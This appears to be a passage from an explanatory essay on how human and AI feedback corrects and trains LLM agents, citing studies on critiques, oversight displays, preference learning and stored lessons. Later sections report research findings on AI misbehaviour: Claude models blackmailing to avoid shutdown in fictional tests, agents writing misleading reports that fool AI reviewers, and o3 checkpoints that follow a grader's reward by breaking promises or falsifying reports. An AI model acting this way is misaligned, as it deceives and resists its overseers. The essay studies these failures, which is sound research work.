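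Ordinary users' complaints also help, though less for stronger models. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and tested whether models could improve the answers with and without seeing the complaints. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 26% without it and 53% with it. These percentages are rough because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with human ones.

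The researchers also ran a cleaner test by planting errors in good answers. For example, they changed a database command that deleted inactive accounts so that it deleted every account. Human checks agreed well with the judging model on these planted errors. Gemini fixed 86.3% of them without feedback and 95.6% with it. A current model may therefore notice a missing condition in a deletion command without help.

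The experiment on real complaints probably understates what people contribute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which removed about half. They excluded, for example, the complaint of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. A model could not learn that preference, or what the company means by a customer, by criticising its own attempt.

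### Hints from human tutors

In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) had people tutor GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a contest for school students. They chose 15 problems that neither model had solved with any automatic method, including Reflexion. With a tutor's hints, GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15, but GPT-3.5 still solved none.

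The tutors had the official solutions, but rules limited what they could reveal. They could suggest a general concept or data structure, walk through an example input and output, and give short directions about where the code went wrong. They could not name the correct algorithm, point to the exact faulty lines or explain what the model had misunderstood. The model could write up to five versions of its code in a session but run only one, and it had three attempts at each problem.

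Some hints were very small. On one problem, GPT-4 found the right strategy after its tutor told it not to use a heap, a common data structure. Other hints came close to the answer. On "The Lost Cow", GPT-4 kept calculating each new position from the current one, and wrote correct code after the tutor told it to calculate from the initial position instead. That hint seems to go further than the rules allowed.

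The experiment shows that GPT-4 was close to solving problems that seemed out of reach based on its scores. It does not measure how useful an ordinary reviewer would be, because the tutors already knew the solutions. Thirteen of the 15 problems came from the easiest of the contest's four levels, and current models would solve most of them without a tutor. GPT-3.5's failure may be more informative today. It responded to the hints with irrelevant fixes, so the same advice can help one model and be useless to another.

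### How much of a correct critique agents use

Better models still don't make full use of correct criticism. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, levelled off below the score it could have reached by applying all the feedback. On AIME, the best models remained 15 to 25 points short after ten attempts. The researchers had another model classify the problems that Claude never solved. Depending on the test, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not applying clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback.

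The researchers could not explain this resistance. Models that were more confident in their first answer were no more resistant, and neither were models answering questions about familiar subjects. Making a model generate 25 answers and discard those it had already tried narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

More recently, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 842 revisions by various models. It judged that 44% dealt with all of the feedback, 34% with some and 22% with none. In one task, an assistant that gives advice on extra income had to decline questions about anything else. GPT-5.2 answered an off-topic question about AI and painting, and the feedback pointed this out. In its four revisions, GPT-5.2 kept answering the question and changed only which painting job it recommended. With similar feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

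Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same code in 48% of its attempts at revision, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) similarly reports that agents running on small models reproduced a failed tool call exactly in 19% of cases, although none would have written that call beforehand. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the transcript, whatever the error message was. A person who quotes a bad command to such an agent in order to criticise it may therefore make the agent more likely to repeat it.

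A revision can also address every point in the critique and still fail because it breaks something that was right before. Yen and colleagues saw this mostly in tasks with many requirements. After reading the critique about the Kellers, the agent might stop merging records that share an address, which would leave one customer in the database under two spellings of her name. The reviewer therefore has to check more than the fault they reported.

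The agent also needs an adequate record of its earlier attempts. When Yen and colleagues replaced those attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on a set of health questions but hardly changed on programming.

### When the critic is wrong

Readily accepting criticism helps an agent only when the criticism is right. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that was told its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model treated this as an order to change the answer, abandoning 22% to 32% of its correct answers and correcting only about 6% of its wrong ones. If it had started with 40 right answers out of 100, it would have lost about 9 to 13 of them and gained about 4.

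That model had a narrow purpose, and stronger general models may behave differently. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a message that only expresses disagreement, such as "are you sure?", from one that supplies new evidence. An agent should keep a sound answer when someone merely disagrees, but reconsider it when given new evidence. Training a model not to yield to mere disagreement can also make it worse at responding to evidence.

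A critic can make this easier by giving a reason that the agent can check. If the reviewer says the Kellers have different dates of birth, the agent can look up the dates and find out whether the reviewer has confused the Kellers with another family.

### Finding the fault first

The critic first has to find something to criticise. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people do this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

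In the first study, participants gave errands to the agent in Magentic-UI and checked the results with its usual trace of steps and screenshots. One errand was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of these, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them ended up with the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

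The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

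For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. They linked each requirement to the evidence for it and marked requirements with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the results as Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the ordinary variation between measurements. For two separate sets of measurements, it is

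$$g=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}}-\bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_{\text{new}}+n_{\text{old}})-9}\right).$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is an average, $s$ is the standard deviation of the two sets combined, and $n$ is the number of measurements in each. The bracket corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

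When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 270.8 seconds with the old trace and 229.6 with the new display. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by the combined standard deviation of 61.7 gives a standardised difference of −0.67. Correcting for the small sample, 13 cases in each condition, changes this to −0.65.

| Measure | Old trace | New display | Hedges' $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
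|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 270.8 s | 229.6 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers | 232.9 s | 221.3 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new display probably saved some time in finding errors, but the interval is also consistent with no effect. The accuracy figures amount to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the old trace and 37 with the new display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each, so the new display did not help them find more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers.

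It did make people more confident about the errors they missed. The ticks may have contributed, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick.

### Help from AI critics

An AI critic can go further than a better display by pointing out suspected faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to criticise code, partly on programs in which contractors had planted bugs and then described them. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

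AI critics now also work without a human reviewer, as in the experiments by Yen and colleagues. The critic that did not know the requirements performed poorly, and better writing would not remove that limit.

A critic may also miss the same errors as the agent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare two revisions by a smaller model, only one of which had fixed a planted error. Gemini preferred the corrected revision in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error itself with or without feedback, but in only 72.2% of cases where it needed feedback to fix it. An AI critic may therefore be weakest on the errors for which the agent most needs outside help. Using a different model as the critic could reduce the overlap, but both models would still lack any information the company hadn't given to either of them.

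AI help can therefore mislead a human critic, but the risk depends on the kind of help. When an AI critic reports that record 2,114 combines two people, the reviewer can open the record and reject the complaint if it is false. This is probably why people working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs. A false green tick is harder to catch, because a tick gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking. An AI critic for the migration could list merged records with different first names or dates of birth, without stating that the rest are fine.

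A list of suspected faults can still draw attention away from everything else. A participant in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained that with an agent's citations, "we can only validate by the path they go through". The reviewer could also open some merged records at random, including ones the AI critic did not flag. If several of the unflagged records combine different people, the reviewer has found a fault in both the critic and the migration.

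## Feedback from which the agent learns

Unlike reflection, learning has to last beyond the task, so the agent has learned from the critique about the Kellers only if it retains some of that critique in the next migration.

A lesson written to a text file is a hard case for this definition, because the model's weights don't change and it might seem to have learned nothing. AgentClick, the review tool from Zhuang and colleagues, keeps such a file, called MEMORY.md. When a user edits a draft and gives a reason, the tool records the feedback there for the agent to use in later runs. In one demonstration, a user asked for emoji and a lighter style in an email, and the agent wrote its next reply in that style without a reminder.

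This counts as learning if the agent keeps using the style after the task ends. The demonstration doesn't show this, since the earlier request may still have been in the agent's context when it wrote the second reply. A stricter test would start a new session, check the style, then delete the line from the file and see whether the old style returns. A note written under the Reflexion procedure could have the same wording, but the agent discards it when the task ends, so it counts as reflection. Saving the lesson to a file counts as learning only if a later run opens the file.

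### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each one consistently. One reviewer may give a migration six out of ten and another seven, and the same reviewer may give both scores on different days. In preference learning, people compare many pairs of attempts, and a reward model, usually another language model, learns from their choices to give the preferred attempts higher scores.

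The link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives attempts A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. When a person does prefer A, the training loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

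$$L=-\ln P(A\succ B).$$

Suppose attempt A keeps the Kellers separate, while attempt B merges them but has a tidier report. The reward model initially scores A at 1.0 and B at 2.0, so it predicts a 0.27 chance that the reviewer will prefer A. The reviewer prefers A, so the loss is $-\ln 0.27\approx1.31$. Raising A's score or lowering B's reduces the loss at a rate of $1-0.27=0.73$. A training step of size 0.5 moves each score by about 0.37, to 1.37 for A and 1.63 for B. The predicted chance rises to 0.43 and the loss falls to 0.84. Real training changes the reward model's weights instead of the two scores directly, so other attempts that resemble A also get higher scores.

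The size of the change depends on how surprising the choice was. If the model already scores A three points above B, a reviewer who prefers A barely changes the scores, while one who clicks on B by mistake changes them about 20 times as much, in the wrong direction.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both has no effect. If both attempts merge the Kellers, the reviewer's choice still raises one attempt's score, and the comparison does not record that both were unacceptable.

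The agent then learns from the reward model by reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the agent directly on the pairs.

### Finding the step that was at fault

A verdict on a long run contains very little information. If one of 200 steps was wrong, finding it can take eight yes-or-no answers even with perfectly chosen questions, because each answer at best halves the number of steps that could be wrong. A verdict such as "Attempt A was better" gives only one answer, and to a question that wasn't chosen to find the wrong step.

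The simplest kind of reinforcement learning applies the result of a run to every step in it. If one faulty step ruins a run of 200, all 200 steps become less likely, including the 199 sound ones. Over many runs this largely evens out, since the sound steps also appear in successful attempts while the faulty one rarely does. But a company that migrates its customers once a year doesn't have enough runs for that to happen.

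With step feedback, the reviewer marks the command that treated blank phone numbers as a match, and training lowers the probability of that command alone. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared the two kinds of feedback on school competition maths problems. One reward model learned from whether final answers were right, and the other from about 800,000 human judgments of single steps. Each model then picked the solution it rated highest from many attempts at each problem. The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and the other did so for 72.4%. The models also had different training data, so the gap is not due only to the kind of feedback.

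Steps in an agent's run are harder to label than steps in a proof. A line of algebra can be judged on its own, but emptying a temporary folder looks harmless until someone discovers that it held the only backup. Reviewers who know how the run ended can label its steps better, although they may blame a reasonable decision for bad luck. Where software can check the result, such as by running tests on a program, developers often use that check instead of step labels. It gives less information about individual steps, but they can run it millions of times without asking anyone.

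### Correcting the agent on its own mistakes

A demonstration shows the agent what it should have done, while a comparison only shows which attempt was better. An expert carries out the migration, and the agent learns to take the same step in the same situation. This method, called imitation learning, has a weakness that grows with the length of the task.

Suppose the agent fails to copy the expert correctly in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the expert met. Its first mistake puts it in a situation the expert never met, such as a database with a half-copied table. It has no examples of what to do there, so it may keep making mistakes until the task ends. Over a task of $T$ steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$, and that mistake can spoil at most $T$ steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most $T\varepsilon\times T=T^2\varepsilon$. For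 $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ this bound is 100, so it doesn't exclude the possibility that every step is wrong.

A more realistic figure assumes that each step has a 0.01 chance of being the first mistake and that every later step is then wrong too. Step $t$ is wrong if a mistake has happened by then, so the expected total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\bigr),$$

which is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ as long as $T\varepsilon$ is small. The next table compares it with an agent that has learned to recover and so makes a mistake in 1% of steps wherever it is.

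| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if the agent never recovers | Wrong steps if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1.0 |

Doubling a short task from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the errors in the middle column but only doubles them in the last.

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a way of getting from the middle column to the last. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published it in 2011. The agent first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then does the task itself, mistakes included, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it got into. These answers join the original demonstrations, the agent trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. The collection now includes an example of what to do about a half-copied table, which the original demonstrations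 lacked because the expert would never have left one.

The expected number of wrong steps is then roughly $T\varepsilon$, or 1 in the worked case, provided that the agent can learn the expert's answers as well in these new situations as in the old ones. The guarantee also depends on how many steps it takes to correct a mistake. If this number is $u$, the agent loses about $T\varepsilon u$ steps in total, which is five in a hundred when $u=5$. If the agent drops the customer table and there is no backup, no later step can restore it, so $u$ is as large as the rest of the task and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

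DAgger is demanding for the expert, who has to say what they would do at every step while the agent is in control. A driver, for example, finds it hard to name the right steering angle without feeling how the car responds. In HG-DAgger, a variant that Zou and colleagues list among the methods for intervening during a task, the person watches, takes over when the agent gets into trouble, brings it back to a safe situation and returns control. Only the steps that the person took are added to the training data.

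Takeovers are more natural to give and concentrate the examples where the agent needs them. They also make learning depend on anomaly detection, because a supervisor who doesn't notice the missing 40,000 records provides no example of what to do about them. A long stretch without a takeover therefore doesn't prove that the agent was doing well. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes giving an agent more freedom as people correct a smaller share of its outputs. That share also falls when reviewers stop checking, so the paper recommends planting known faults from time to time to find out whether reviewers are still checking.

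### Lessons kept outside the weights

The methods so far change the model's weights. Weber and Taneja, who work at the software company Pheo, would do that only in a second phase. In the first, each correction goes into a store of earlier decisions, and the agent retrieves the relevant ones when it starts similar work. A correction takes effect within hours, and the company can undo it by deleting the entry. Once enough corrections have accumulated, they become training pairs, with the person's version preferred to the agent's. A human correction gets a weight of 1.0 and a comparison made by software between 0.2 and 0.5. Their pilot had 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and a language model scored the output before any person corrected it, so the pilot does not show how much the corrections help.

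An agent can learn from a user's edits even if the user never meant to teach it. People usually change an agent's draft before they use it, and PRELUDE, a framework that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to reduce the amount of editing they have to do. After each edit, a language model compares the draft with the final version and writes down a preference that would explain the difference, such as "short sentences, no greeting". It stores this with a description of the document. When a new request arrives, the agent looks up the most similar earlier documents and adds their preferences to its instructions, so the same person can get informal emails to friends and formal ones to a lawyer. Gao and colleagues tested the idea with a language model playing the user.

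The user can read and correct the inferred preference, which nobody can do with a model weight. The preference may well be wrong, because an edit doesn't include the reason for it. If an employee changes "Mrs Keller" to "Maria" in a letter about the merged record, they may prefer first names, or the agent may have addressed the wrong woman. AgentClick avoids some of this guesswork by asking for the reason.

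In *VeriPhy*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much stored lessons can help. VeriPhy checks AI-generated videos. A planner splits the request for a video into claims, such as "one ball bounces off the wall", and chooses how to check each. People had recorded the videos' flaws. When VeriPhy missed a recorded flaw, a language model read the trace and wrote a lesson, for example to count objects separately at the beginning, middle and end. The researchers grouped similar lessons and added the resulting 33 to the planner's instructions, without changing any weights.

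They then tested the planner on 306 other videos with 502 recorded flaws, leaving out any video whose request had contributed to a lesson.

| Lessons added | Videos they came from | Flaws found, of 502 | Claims per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 340 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 25 | 375 | 15.1 |
| 13 | 50 | 377 | 16.0 |
| 19 | 75 | 374 | 16.1 |
| 33 | 117 | 375 | 16.7 |

The full set of lessons raised the share of flaws found from 67.7% to 74.7%. VeriPhy found 62 flaws that it had previously missed and missed 27 that it had previously found, a net gain of 35 that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the first eight lessons were enough to produce the whole gain. Those eight were about actions, yet the planner also found ten more flaws in on-screen text. Xu and colleagues think the early lessons worked as one general instruction to break a request into smaller claims, and the last column is consistent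 with that. If so, the people who recorded misses in the other 92 videos did not increase the total number of flaws found.

The gain may also come with more false alarms, because a system that checks more claims has more chances to object to a good video. The researchers could not measure how often VeriPhy does this, since every video in the collection has at least one flaw. In an earlier test, only 26% of VeriPhy's objections matched a recorded flaw, although some of the rest may have been real defects that the annotators left out.

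Nobody knows in advance which lessons are worth keeping. Xu and colleagues designed a filter to admit a lesson only after it had proved useful. They left the filter out because in a trial it rejected all 80 candidates, 41 of them because no situation that called for the lesson had come up. They also gave the planner every lesson every time, since choosing the relevant ones would have taken 132 extra model calls for a request with only four claims. A company that stores a rule for each complaint will have both problems, and its rules can contradict each other.

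### Critiques as training data

A written critique can't be used directly in the Bradley–Terry formula, which requires a choice between two attempts. The usual solution is to revise the attempt in line with the critique and then train the model on the revision. A language model now often does the revising instead of a person.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct bad behaviour in its Claude 4 models, which in fictional tests had done things such as blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers wrote a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted an answer, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and rewrote the answer to fit. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on the rewritten answers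 cut its misbehaviour in three such tests from 22% to about 1%, while training on answers that had not been rewritten left it at 19%.

Removing bad answers from training data reduced misbehaviour much less than improving the answers did. Kutasov and colleagues collected about 10,000 transcripts of situations like those in their tests. Training on only the transcripts where the model behaved well reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the model also explained its values in them. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports something similar for Google's Gemini. For some unwanted behaviours, removing a small set of training examples made no difference, but having another model answer the same questions eliminated the behaviour. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects training examples may therefore achieve less than one who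 rewrites them.

In Anthropic's procedure, AI feedback has replaced human judgement of each answer. Claude wrote the dilemmas, answers and revisions, and a language model filtered them. People wrote the constitution and the instructions, chose the tests and decided which version to train on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents also designed the training. They worked on ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results. Each of these faults already had a public test of whether a method worked, but the company has no such test for its own idea of a customer.

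An AI reviewer can also be fooled by the work it is judging. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents whose reports convinced AI reviewers that the agents had achieved something when they had not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for exactly that kind of cheating. If the reviewer's verdict decides what the agent learns, training rewards the agent for writing convincing reports, whether or not they are true.

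### A learner that pleases the grader

The main objection to training on feedback is that the agent learns from the verdict rather than from what the person giving it wanted. Training reinforces anything that improves the verdict, whether or not the work is better.

Xu and colleagues used VeriPhy's criticism without any training, by rewriting the requests for flawed videos and generating the videos again. By VeriPhy's own judgement, 49 of 65 implausible videos became plausible. But the share of all 589 videos that an independent model rated acceptable barely changed, from 22.8% to 23.1%. The new videos may have improved in a way that only VeriPhy can detect, or they may only have become better at passing its checks.

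A trained model might go further and deliberately aim for a favourable verdict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, a stray piece of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number.

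Such conflicts are rarely so visible, because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably separate them, since a model can act on a belief about the grader without stating it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

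Two copies of a model were each trained on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, an automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how an AI behaved, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The preferences were taught through training because a capable model might treat a statement in the prompt as false or detect a test, although using the prompt would have been simpler. The opposing party is necessary because a model trained only on documents about the grader might generalise the grader's preference to everyone else.

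If $R$ is how often a copy shows some behaviour $f$, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

In the first term, the grader $G$ favours the behaviour and the developer $D$ opposes it. In the second, they swap positions. A model that ignores both of them gets a score of 0, and one that always follows the grader gets a score of 1.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are versions saved during training. These checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then cannot finish its coding task without it.

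| | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A similar pattern appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports, and in choices of pure style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints leaned more towards the grader's preference, while their choices between users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the trend, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for it.

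They also tried the method on models with a known bias. After other researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, its average lean towards the grader on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

The grader in these experiments was a program, and the checkpoints were not finished products, so the results do not show that released agents try to please human reviewers. But the same mechanism could work with a human grader. If the supervisor of the migration always opens the summary and the first ten merged records, and training rewards the supervisor's approval, an agent can earn it by getting just those right.

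More feedback of the same kind may not fix this problem. A reviewer who marks down a broken promise may teach the model to keep its promises, or only that this reviewer checks them, and the model will then earn the same reward whichever it learned. If reviewers opened records at random, the agent at least couldn't predict which ones they would check, so it would have reason to treat every record as important.

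### Whether good behaviour carries over

Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence that feedback can teach more than what a grader checks. In their advice conversations, the model only talks to a user who faces a dilemma, whereas the tests put the model itself in a dilemma and let it act. Even so, three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) helped as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit.

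Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such scenarios. This is what one would expect if Sonnet 4.5 had partly learned to pass a particular test rather than to behave well in general.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in a smaller model the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Such documents can also change what a model learns from the same feedback. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both identical alignment training, and the models ended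 up with different values. Similarly, an agent that has read the company's definition of a customer might take the correction about the Kellers to mean "one record per person", while another might take it to mean "never merge records at one address".

None of this rules out reward-seeking. A model could learn from the advice conversations that graders generally like careful ethical reasoning, and produce it whenever it suspects it is being graded. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating. Running the test with the two sets of documents before and after the advice training would show whether the model's behaviour still depends on what it thinks the grader wants.

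Varied training may encourage both good behaviour and reward-seeking. Anthropic found that adding variety to its safety exercises, such as descriptions of tools that the model had no use for, made the good behaviour spread further. But *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Apollo Research's mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning, predicts that variety favours any strategy that works everywhere, including seeking reward. The two are compatible if the outcome depends on what the varied exercises have in common. For example, if all of them reward honesty, then honesty also works everywhere, and variety would favour it too.

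OpenAI had less success. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. Whether the documents described good or bad AIs made little difference in realistic tests of chat and agent work. OpenAI used a different model and different documents, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it suggests that the benefit depends on details that nobody yet understands.

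Anthropic's researchers have since become more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A company that has taught its agent about shared addresses therefore can't assume that the agent has learned what a customer is. It can test this with cases that the correction didn't mention, such as a father and son with the same name, or one woman with two addresses.

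## Whether human feedback makes agents aligned and reliable

Suppose the company has someone validate the migration plan, approve risky commands, watch the run, criticise the result and decide what the agent should remember. The company would then like to conclude that its agent is aligned and reliable.

Zou and colleagues argue for such an arrangement because agents need information they can't work out for themselves, they make errors that somebody has to correct, and in areas such as healthcare somebody must be able to overrule them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add a reason for having a person present during the run. Developers cannot test every sequence of actions beforehand, because an agent chooses its own steps, and a reviewer who sees only the finished output will miss some errors.

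The strongest version of the argument has six premises:

1. People know things about the goal that the agent cannot infer.
2. Different faults appear at different stages, so one checkpoint cannot cover them.
3. People who check at those stages find the faults.
4. The agent acts on what they say.
5. The checks do not all fail together.
6. Human attention keeps pace as agents become faster and more capable.

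The conclusion that human feedback "underpins" alignment and reliability is ambiguous. It could mean that no agent can be aligned or reliable without feedback, that every agent that receives feedback will be both, or only that agents with feedback do better on average than agents without it.

Whether human feedback is necessary depends mainly on what people know and where faults appear. It is sufficient only if none of the six premises seriously fails. Feedback can help even if people find only some of the faults and agents act on only some of the advice, as long as mistaken feedback doesn't do more harm than the correct feedback does good. Sometimes it does, as in the study by He and colleagues, where people's edits spoiled a good plan for setting an alarm.

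The answer may also differ for alignment and reliability, because repeated test runs can reveal an unreliable agent without anyone judging its behaviour, but not one that consistently does the wrong thing.

### What people know that the agent doesn't

Zou and colleagues list login details, payment details, specialist knowledge and unstated limits among the things agents can't reliably infer. With the right access, an agent can find much of this itself, for example by reading a policy document or looking up how staff handled earlier duplicates, and it can ask if it is still unsure. The list should get shorter as agents get better at searching and remembering.

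Preferences that people have not yet formed are harder for an agent to look up. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence and declines meetings. Each refusal has a sensible reason, such as a full diary or a minor topic. But over a week, the agent disproportionately turns away students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She never told the agent to protect time for students, and it could not have found that preference in a document. She may not have realised how much she cared about it until she saw the pattern.

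People sometimes work out their goal only after seeing what the agent has done, but they have the authority to decide from the start. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) gives the example of the instruction "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. An agent might correctly predict that the traveller would accept one, but it would still need permission to spend the money. A person is therefore needed to grant authority, though not to give feedback at every stage.

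The supervisor may also be the wrong person to ask. Alignment concerns what the people affected want, and Anna and Maria Keller know better than a database supervisor whether they are one customer. Zhu and Cai distinguish the people affected from the person who delegates the task, and say that those affected need their own ways to object and obtain a remedy. If the company collects feedback only from its supervisor, it may not learn of a mistake in the Kellers' records until one of them complains.

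### Where faults appear

*Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) sorts 19 causes of failure into planning, execution and writing the final response. A reviewer could in principle spot an impossible plan before the agent starts, but a missing software package or a wrong parameter can be detected only when the agent acts.

An agent can fail even with a correct plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents that received accurate high-level plans still completed only 36.4% of their tasks, and about a third of their actions changed nothing on the page. Zhu and Cai write that a reviewer who approves only the plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, and that one who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

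Checking early might still be enough if most trouble starts early. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) offers some support for this. Language models classified 6,967 mistakes from failed software and computer-use runs. Most were in acting (45.1%) or planning (24.0%), but the chains of errors tended to begin with other kinds of mistake. Around 70 to 75% of mistakes in reasoning, in memory, or about tools and the environment were roots, meaning they set off later ones.

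But many of these false beliefs form only after the agent has started work. If the agent misreads the contents of the old database halfway through the migration, the person who reviewed its plan could not have caught the mistake. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually.

A check at the end is more likely to cover every error, since all of them have happened by then. But it comes too late to prevent irreversible damage, so the number of checkpoints an agent needs depends partly on how much of its work people can undo.

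### Whether people find the faults and agents listen

People often miss faults in an agent's work. Participants fixed only 39% of the silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, and Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. These figures may understate what people can catch, since the participants were doing somebody else's work with little at stake. Better displays can help, but people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions with the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested. Human feedback is therefore helpful, but well short of sufficient to make agents aligned and reliable.

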